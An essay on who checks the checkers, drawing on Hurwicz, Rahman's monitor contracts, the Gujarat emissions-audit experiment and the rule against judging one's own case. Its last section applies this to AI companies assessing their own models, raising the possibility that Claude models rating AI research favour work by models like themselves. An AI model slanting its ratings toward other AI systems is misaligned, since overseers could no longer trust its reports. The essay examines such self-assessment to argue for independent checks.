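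This is a mistake in applying the rubric, and a second member can find it by marking the proposal again. The more carefully she follows the instructions, the more such mistakes she will find.

But the rubric also rewards applicants for exaggerating. If the true figure is nearer 900, the second member will still give the proposal 5 because she is following the rubric, and so will a third member and a fourth. Clearer instructions could make things worse, because the members would agree more often and might take their agreement as a sign that the rubric was working.

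One way to find the fault is to bring in someone with different criteria. A nurse who has run clinics in the county might ask how many people each project could reach, and notice that fewer than 12,000 people there have the condition. Her ranking of the proposals would then differ from the committee's. The difference doesn't show who is right, since she may have blind spots too, but it gives the members something specific to check. She also needs a reason to speak up and enough authority for the members to listen.

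The other way is to wait for results. If the foundation checks 20 finished projects and finds that most helped about a tenth of the people they had promised to help, it will know that it can't rely on applicants' figures. This works well here because everyone can agree on how to count the people a project helped. Results are harder to use for checking a criterion such as originality, partly because people disagree about what counts as success.

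Suppose the committee funds only proposals that score at least 16 out of 20. A funded project that got 1 for originality must have full marks on the other three criteria, while one that got 5 could have as few as 11 out of 15 on them. If the committee compares its funded projects, it may find that the unoriginal ones did as well as the original ones, or better, because they were stronger on the other criteria. The members might wrongly conclude that originality doesn't matter.

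They could avoid some of this by comparing projects with similar marks on the other criteria, but they would also have to find out what happened to the proposals they rejected. Cortes and Lawrence did this for NeurIPS by tracing 680 papers rejected in 2014 and recording where they ended up and how often they were cited. This is fairly easy for a conference, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because they may improve the paper first, and citations partly reflect fashion. Many rejected grant proposals never become projects, so the foundation could fund a few of them by lottery each year, including some with low marks for originality, and compare their results with those of the projects it chose. It would have to spend money on proposals rejected under its own rubric, and it might wait years to learn whether the rubric was wrong.

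Marking proposals twice can sometimes reveal a fault in the rubric too. If two careful members usually agree about clarity but often differ by three marks on originality, they probably understand "originality" differently, and the committee needs to define it. The NeurIPS committees may have had a similar problem, if their reviewers disagreed about what makes a good paper. But this method finds only faults that make people disagree, and every careful member would give the exaggerated proposal the same 5 marks.

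## Who reviews the reviewer

The nurse who doubts the applicants' figures might be careless or have friends among the applicants. The trustee could hire somebody to check her work, but who would check that person? The Roman poet Juvenal asked much the same about husbands who set guards over their wives, since the guards might be no more trustworthy than the wives. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

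If every guard needs a guard, we need infinitely many guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks anybody who reads a newspaper can see that Glaucon was too hopeful, but he also thinks Juvenal was too gloomy.

This regress resembles the one in which every criterion needs a further criterion. But guards need a motive to be honest rather than the justification that a criterion needs, and people can have that motive even if nobody has certified them. A chain of guards can therefore end in ways that a chain of justifications can't.

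### How a chain of guards can end

Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Hurwicz objects that this test usually counts only the moves the rules allow. A player with no better legal move might still gain by cheating. He says enforcement succeeds when cheating, given its real consequences, is less attractive than obeying.

A few rules enforce themselves, such as the rule against leaving a car park by the wrong exit when spikes will slash your tyres, but most need people to enforce them. Hurwicz thinks some people, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest enough to enforce rules without supervision and powerful enough to make others behave, but he doesn't want to rely on them. If corrupt officials answer to elected supervisors, voters can dismiss those supervisors. The voters don't need guards of their own because the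 corruption harms them.

He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who split it with their own superiors. Unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. This helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they may have acted entirely out of self-interest.

These examples show that a chain can end, but not that it usually will. Voters can't punish corruption they don't know about, and the officials might have preferred a large enough share of the bribes. Hurwicz himself mentions Prohibition as a law that nobody managed to enforce.

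Hurwicz also suggests a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says this works if being watched makes people honest, but that assumption is in doubt. If guard 1 steals the treasure and splits it three ways, none of them has a selfish reason to report the theft. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of guards who have no ethical motives and can each strike corrupt bargains with their neighbours. Strulovici concludes that the answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one" unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. His assumptions are harsh, but the result suggests that mutual checking depends on having some honest guards or making it hard for guards to bargain.

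Random checks make a long chain of reviewers much less work than it sounds. Suppose the foundation commissions 1,000 reviews, and at each level somebody repeats a random fifth of the work done at the level below. There would be 200 checks, then 40, then 8, and then one or two. However long the chain, the total is about 1,250 pieces of work. Once only eight checks are left to verify, the trustee could do it herself, and she has no reason to deceive herself about the result.

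Reviewers must also have something to lose. If a false review earns a reviewer a $100 bribe and a check has a one-in-five chance of exposing it, the penalty must exceed $500 to deter somebody who cares only about money. If the chance is one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $10,000. The foundation can run fewer checks by raising the penalty, but only up to the amount it can collect from a reviewer.

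### Questions whose answers the owner knows

Repeating a review is sometimes impossible or impractical. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who has no time to count the till each night, so she hires Bob to count it and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

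In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting the till, so he has to do his job to be sure of his wage.

The same idea works when the monitor is watching a person. Robinson monitors a worker named Friday, and each of them finds an honest day's effort as unpleasant as losing $1. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson doesn't know which instruction Friday received. Suppose that Friday's instruction is to work on 90% of days. When the owner asks Robinson to monitor, she pays him as follows:

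| Friday's secret instruction | Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $1.11 | $0 |
| Shirk | $0 | $10 |

If Robinson stays in bed and always reports that Friday worked, he earns an average of 0.9 × $1.11, or about $1 a day. If he always reports that Friday shirked, he earns 0.1 × $10, which is also $1. If he watches Friday, who does as instructed, he is right every time and earns $2 on average, or $1 after the cost of his effort, so he is just willing to monitor. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, guessing is worth $1.10 and monitoring $1.20, so he will prefer to monitor. In general, if Friday is instructed to work with probability p, the payments are 1/p for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − p) for correctly reporting shirking.

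Friday needs a reason to work too. The owner asks Robinson to monitor on only some days, perhaps one in ten, and Friday doesn't know which. Friday earns $10 if the owner told him to work and told Robinson to monitor, and Robinson confirms that Friday worked. That averages $1 for each day he works, which just makes up for the effort.

The owner can make both the monitoring and the secret shirking rarer, and so get as close as she likes to a firm where Friday always works and Robinson hardly ever has to watch. She can't eliminate the shirking entirely, because Robinson would then know the right answer without looking. The payments also grow without limit as the shirking becomes rarer. If the owner asks for shirking on one day in a hundred, Robinson's reward for reporting it must be $100. She can avoid losing Friday's work by asking him to do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing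 the colour of his socks.

Organisations already test people with cases where the right response is known. According to Rahman, supervisors at American airports sometimes put images of bombs on security staff's X-ray screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, workers assess some images whose quality is already known.

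Rahman took the title of his 2012 article in the *American Economic Review* from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who asked in 1972 how a firm could monitor its monitors. He mentions Hurwicz only in a footnote about Juvenal, but his contract is an example of the system Hurwicz was looking for, in which self-interest makes guards do their job.

Alchian and Demsetz wanted the monitor to own the firm. Rahman replies that if Robinson, the monitor, owned it, he would have no reason to confirm that Friday, the worker, had worked, because he would then have to pay Friday himself. If Friday owned it, he would know the answers to his own trick questions and could disobey his own instructions to avoid paying Robinson. So a third person has to keep the secret and make the payments, and she has to be trusted. Ann, for example, could take $50 from the till, deny it and refuse to pay Bob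 for reporting the mismatch. Rahman avoids this problem in his main model by assuming that somebody can verify the secret instructions afterwards. The chain of monitoring ends with an owner who wants accurate reports and has committed herself to paying for them.

Collusion is a problem here too. If Friday tells Robinson his instruction, Robinson can collect his money without watching, and neither has to make an effort. Rahman offers a version of the contract that gives Friday no reason to tell the truth about his instruction, but it can't stop Robinson from buying the information. He says adding another worker would make it possible to prevent this.

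Some monitors might be able to take shortcuts that no test could detect. Rahman argues that the owner can allow them. If a shortcut is undetectable whatever anybody else does, the monitor's reports must depend on the workers' behaviour exactly as they would if he had followed his instructions, so they will still expose workers who shirk. He might then have a further undetectable shortcut, but if he has only finitely many options, the series of shortcuts must end.

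The contract rewards Robinson for matching an answer the owner already has. That is fine when the question is whether Friday worked. But if the trustee wrongly thinks repeat trials are worthless and uses one as a trick question, a reviewer who sees its value will fail.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for filing false reports. Even so, factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

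In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pollution limit? | The authorities | The authorities |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
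| Who pays the auditor? | The factory | A central fund |
| Who checks the readings? | Hardly anybody | Engineering colleges recheck a random 20% |
| Who can punish the factory? | The regulator | The regulator |

In the first year, every auditor under the new rules received 45,000 rupees per factory. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

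The ordinary audits badly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

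Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement wasn't just due to better firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

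About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than in the other group, mostly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group strongly affected this figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

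The regulator's penalties probably explain why pollution fell without many more factories complying. A factory slightly over the limit rarely faced closure or lost its electricity, but one that exceeded the limit more than tenfold faced a closure warning or disconnection over 70% of the time. So once auditors began to report honestly, the dirtiest factories had good reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on the reports, while the others could carry on much as before.

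The experiment doesn't show how much each change mattered, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned the bonus at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with some rechecks.

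Nobody rechecked the engineering colleges' readings, so the checking ended with them. There were good reasons to trust them. They didn't audit factories of this kind, so they had no clients to please, and their readings didn't cluster suspiciously under the limit. They also did most of the measuring in the final survey, but any error they made equally at all factories couldn't explain the difference between the two groups.

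The experiment also didn't change the pollution limits. If the authorities had doubled the limit for particles, many more factories would have complied, and honest auditors would have reported that. Independence made the auditors better at applying the standard, but it couldn't show whether 150 milligrams was the right limit. Accurate readings could help researchers find out. Researchers who compared local illness with the old reports would have thought that people were falling ill near factories emitting just under 150 milligrams, when many of those factories were emitting far more.

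### When nobody else can judge

Lawyers have long held that no one should be a judge in their own case (*nemo iudex in sua causa*). In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied this rule to a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine and imprison people for practising without its licence. He objected that the college's officers were both judges and parties. Thomas Hobbes argued that someone who stands to gain from a verdict has in effect taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one.

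Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the rule that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. American legislators often draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own salaries. Each Supreme Court justice decides whether they are too biased to hear a case, and nobody can review the decision. Vermeule doesn't think all these arrangements are good, but he thinks breaking the rule is never enough to condemn them.

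Sometimes no impartial reviewer is available. In 1816 the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overturn state courts' decisions on federal law. Critics feared that federal judges would use this power to extend their own authority. Justice Joseph Story answered that the final decision had to rest with somebody. As Vermeule explains, if federal courts didn't judge the limits of their own power, state courts would judge the limits of theirs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues more generally that, unless appeals go on forever, somebody has the last word and is therefore ruling on whether their own view is acceptable.

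Waldron is right that somebody must have the last word, but whoever has it may have no stake in the answer. A court that settles a boundary dispute between two farmers gains nothing either way. Even when everybody has a stake, some have a bigger one than others. Vermeule accepts that we should compare the biases of all the possible judges.

When federal judges have sued over their own pay, every judge who could hear the case has had a financial interest in it. Courts have allowed such cases under the "rule of necessity", under which a conflict of interest that would disqualify every judge disqualifies none. Vermeule doubts that hearing these cases is necessary, since the courts could refuse them and leave the judges to seek help from politicians.

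In other cases an outsider is available but would cost too much or know too little. Players in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments call their own lines because referees are expensive. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge the charges, an arrangement much like the one Coke had condemned. The Court held that combining the two jobs didn't necessarily create an unconstitutional risk of bias, and that forbidding the combination would disrupt too many procedures that worked well.

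Bringing in an outsider can also make an institution less independent. James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he didn't want the states to pay them either, because that would make them dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", and the same applies to the auditors in Gujarat. An outsider may not stay independent for long. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of the state's independent commission on electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats.

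Vermeule recommends looking for other protections when we let people judge their own cases. Members of Congress set their own salaries, but a change can't take effect until after the next election. Each house can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. The grants committee could similarly delay any change to its rubric until the members who voted for it have left.

His argument is convincing, but people who want to judge their own cases will be quick to say that outsiders don't understand the subject, and we should ask them for evidence. The factories in Gujarat couldn't have used this excuse for choosing their own auditors, because the engineering colleges could take the same measurements and had no stake in the results.

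### Companies that assess their own AI models

The argument from expertise is stronger for companies that develop advanced AI, since many of the people who best understand a company's models work for it. But these companies also write the risk thresholds they use to judge their models, whereas the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors but not the pollution limits.

Anthropic's main document of this kind is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite of which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake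 it. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from accepting that argument. An outside auditor who checked whether the company was following its policy could have found it fully compliant both before and after the change.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company disclosed that its own models made the ratings, so it devised the measure, chose the raters and supplied the work they rated. To check whether the models favoured work by a model like themselves, Anthropic could use the Gujarat method and have outsiders rate a random fifth of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. That would show whether the models had applied the definition of "leads" correctly, though people could still dispute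 the definition.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than people who only test its finished products. But the auditors in Gujarat had access too, and they still filed false reports when the factories hired and paid them. Evaluators will be more independent if someone outside the company chooses them, their pay doesn't depend on what they find, and the company can't stop them from publishing their findings.

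On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment or political pressure but no legal penalty under the accord. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were mostly those the regulator was likely to shut down.
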